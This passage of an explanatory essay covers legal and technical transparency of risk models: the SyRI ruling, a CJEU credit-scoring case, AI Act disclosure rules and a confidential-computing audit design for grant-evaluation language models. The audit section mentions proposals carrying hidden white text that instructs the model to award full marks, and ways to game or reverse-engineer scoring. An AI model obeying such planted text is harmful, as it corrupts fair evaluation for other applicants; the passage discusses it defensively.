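The claimants were a coalition of civil society groups, including Privacy First and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, joined by the trade union confederation FNV. They called SyRI a dragnet that secretly processed the data of large groups of people, and said it used deep learning and data mining. They also argued, with support from the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, that it stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree.

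The state's secrecy weakened its defence because the court could not check this description. The court assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to its purpose. The court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, given undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. It also agreed that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves.

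The court held that SyRI failed on proportionality because the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The law did not state which objective facts could justify suspicion or how the model worked. People who were flagged could therefore hardly defend themselves, and people whose data was processed without a hit could not tell whether the government had used it properly.

Outsiders also couldn't assess the risk of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. If 2% of households cheat in each of two neighbourhoods and investigators search only one, every case they find will come from that one and seem to confirm its reputation. The court saw a real risk that the model would link suspicion to poverty or an immigrant background, though it didn't consider targeting such districts unlawful in every case. The analysts' check for mistakes didn't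 reassure the judges, because the analysts' method was secret too.

The court's other main objection was that no independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed all the agencies' files together. Each agency judged for itself whether the project needed the files it held. Publishing the model would not have resolved this objection.

### What the state had to disclose

The ruling did not oblige the state to disclose anything. The court refused the claimants' request for the risk models and indicators from two projects. It said that they could seek these through an administrative court, and that the unlawfulness of the SyRI legislation did not oblige the state to hand over the model.

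The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people they represented. It left in place the general provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. Because the breach of Article 8 was enough to decide the case, the court did not rule on whether SyRI also violated particular articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The judgment doesn't forbid all secret models. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate for it. A new law might therefore keep the indicators from the public if, for example, an independent body examined them before each project, though the court did not say which safeguards would be enough. SyRI failed the last of the four conditions for hiding a limitation because the people who needed the information could not see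 the model and had no independent party to check it for them.

### Explaining a score without giving away the formula

Five years later the EU's highest court described a way to let a judge see information claimed to be secret, which the Dutch government had not done. An Austrian customer had tried to get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. The agency told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and sent her a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

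An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that a woman scored by an agency should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the agency's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). When a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, that person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula would not satisfy this right because it isn't concise or intelligible, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

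If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law did.

This is a sensible division, but a plain explanation can reveal more than a company expects. Suppose that a credit model is a weighted sum, like the bank's in the section on copying models, and that an applicant falls short of the threshold by g points. Her letter says that any one of three changes would have been just enough: €200 more income a month, two more years at her address, or one loan fewer. If Δ is the size of a change and w the weight of that factor, then

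w₁ · Δ₁ = w₂ · Δ₂ = w₃ · Δ₃ = g

so each weight is g / Δ. A year at the same address is worth as much as €100 of monthly income, and a loan costs as much as €200 of it. She doesn't know g, but it affects only the scale, so one letter has given her the relative weight of all three factors. With a neural network, the same letter would describe only applicants much like her.

For a lender this may be tolerable, because an applicant who really earns €200 more is probably a better risk. A fraud investigator would be less willing to tell someone which garage to give up to avoid being flagged. The European judgment concerns trade secrets and other people's data, and it doesn't address whether recipients will use an explanation to cheat. It might not have applied to SyRI anyway, because the court in The Hague left open whether a risk report counted as a fully automated decision.

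### What the AI Act sends to whom

The EU's AI Act also entitles different recipients to different information. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), these instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations, and any known or foreseeable circumstance in which proper use, or reasonably foreseeable misuse, could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they include the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data.

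The IET wants organisations to keep most of these details strictly confidential, which is compatible with the Act only if users count as insiders. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the instructions, but a manual that goes to every buyer of a mass-market product will not stay secret for long. The provider therefore has to describe a danger without giving enough detail to reproduce it, such as by warning about printed clothing without including the pattern.

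Article 11 requires the provider to prepare fuller technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into service. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, this documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products, the information they need to judge whether the system complies with the Act. Authorities that monitor the market can also demand source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient.

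In return, Article 78 obliges the authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The duty also covers information whose release would hinder inspections or harm public security. This makes it easier for a manufacturer to disclose a flaw it has not fixed. However, an office that holds such files on hundreds of products is an attractive target, as METR was. Companies can also use secrecy to obstruct the regulator, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that trade secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce, even with this protection.

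The duty of confidentiality already applies, but the duties to inform do not. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates, which also apply to Article 11:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for instance in employment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure.
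- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

The National Law Review lists machinery among these products, so the later date would probably apply to the factory camera, if the Act's rules cover it directly. Until then, a factory has to rely on older safety law or write a demand for the information into its purchase contract.

### Auditing a grant model that nobody may see

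A regulator who has examined a model in confidence still needs to know that the organisation is using the same model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a technical solution for public agencies that use a language model to help assess research proposals. Applicants who knew the model and its scoring rubric could tailor their proposals to the model and neglect the science, but unsuccessful applicants need a way to check that the agency followed its declared procedure.

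The design relies on confidential computing, whose protected area can prove to outsiders which program it is running, and on hashes, which change if anyone alters the file. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before the evaluations start, the agency signs and publishes a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. This commits the agency to them without revealing them.
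2. When a proposal arrives, the agency records the hash of the original file. It then removes hidden material, such as white text that instructs the model to award full marks, notes anything suspicious, and records the hash of the cleaned text.
3. The processor measures what it has loaded into the protected area and signs the result. An outside verifier compares this measurement with the manifest.
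4. Inside the protected area, the model reads the cleaned text and writes its scores and reasons.
5. The program puts the evaluation, the hashes, the processor's statement and a timestamp into one bundle, and signs it before anything leaves the protected area.
6. The agency stores the bundle in a log that reveals any later deletion or change, and gives it to a panel of human reviewers, who make the final decision.

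In Bicakci's design, the agency sends the applicant a score report and sends the bundle to an auditor, who handles appeals. The applicant can check the bundle herself only if the agency or the auditor gives it to her. She could then hash her own copy of the proposal and compare the result with the recorded hash. She could also check that the processor's signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the manifest, that nobody has changed the scores since the model produced them, and that the timestamp predates her complaint.

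None of them shows that the evaluation was good, because a biased model with a foolish rubric also produces valid bundles. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and the service that verifies its statements. The academic teams that recovered signing keys from server processors in 2025 had physical access to the machines, as does an agency that runs its own server. The agency cleans the proposals outside the protected area, so an auditor must check that step separately. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the manifest, and would prefer that an independent body keep it.

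Two further weaknesses look repairable. The first is that a hash conceals the rubric only if nobody can guess its contents, as with Cylance's hashed strings. Suppose applicants know the rubric's wording from an earlier year and lack only the weights of its five criteria, which are multiples of 5% and add up to 100%. A laptop can hash all 3,876 possible versions and compare them with the published hash in moments. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the rubric file before computing the hash.

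The bundle also doesn't prove that the agency ran the model only once. A language model may score the same proposal differently each time, so an official could run the model five times and log only the lowest score. Numbering the runs inside the protected area would make missing ones easier to spot.

Bicakci reports no working version and says that an agency would have to measure how much the protection slows the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was correct without revealing the model, would remove the need to trust the chip. He thinks they currently require far too much computation for large language models. They may be more practical for a camera whose model has a few million parameters.

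This design alone would not have made SyRI lawful. It could have proved that the inspectorate used the same indicators for everyone, but the court wanted to know whether those indicators justified suspicion and whether they discriminated. Someone independent would still have had to examine the model. The earlier work that Bicakci builds on comes closer to allowing such an examination, because the test runs inside the protected area and outsiders can verify which model produced the results. An independent inspector could test for bias this way without taking a copy of the model.

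### The operator who was not told

The same technique could let a factory confirm that its camera runs the model an inspector approved, without seeing any parameters. The factory would not learn from this that the model often misses people who kneel. Someone has to disclose that limitation, because a worker who doesn't know about it may cause the accident that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 100 factories use the camera, and that in each one somebody kneels in the danger zone twice a week while the arm is switched on. Over 50 working weeks, that happens 10,000 times. If the camera misses one kneeling person in ten, the arm keeps moving beside someone 1,000 times a year. If a warning persuades workers to press the stop button first half the time, it prevents 500 of these dangerous situations. Secrecy would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 500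 equally dangerous acts of sabotage a year, and it is hard to believe that it would. By the same reasoning, secrecy is the better choice for the printed jacket pattern, because nobody will wear it by accident.

The makers can therefore give each person the part they need:

| Who | What they need to know | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Worker beside the arm | The arm may not stop for someone who kneels, so press the stop button first | Test figures, the jacket pattern |
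| Factory's safety engineer | Results for each posture, situations nobody has tested, the fact that some clothing defeats the camera | The parameters, the exact pattern |
| Inspector | Full documentation, the inventory of training images, the pattern, a way to test the model | Source code, unless other checks fail |

Under Article 13, the information would reach only the second row, because the instructions go to the deployer, which here is the factory. If the engineer files the data sheet away, it does not help the worker.

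If a manufacturer gives workers a rule such as "press stop before reaching under the arm" without explaining why, the rule protects them only as long as they obey it. A worker who believes that the camera will stop the arm anyway has little reason to obey when stopping means losing a minute of production and the shift is already behind its quota.
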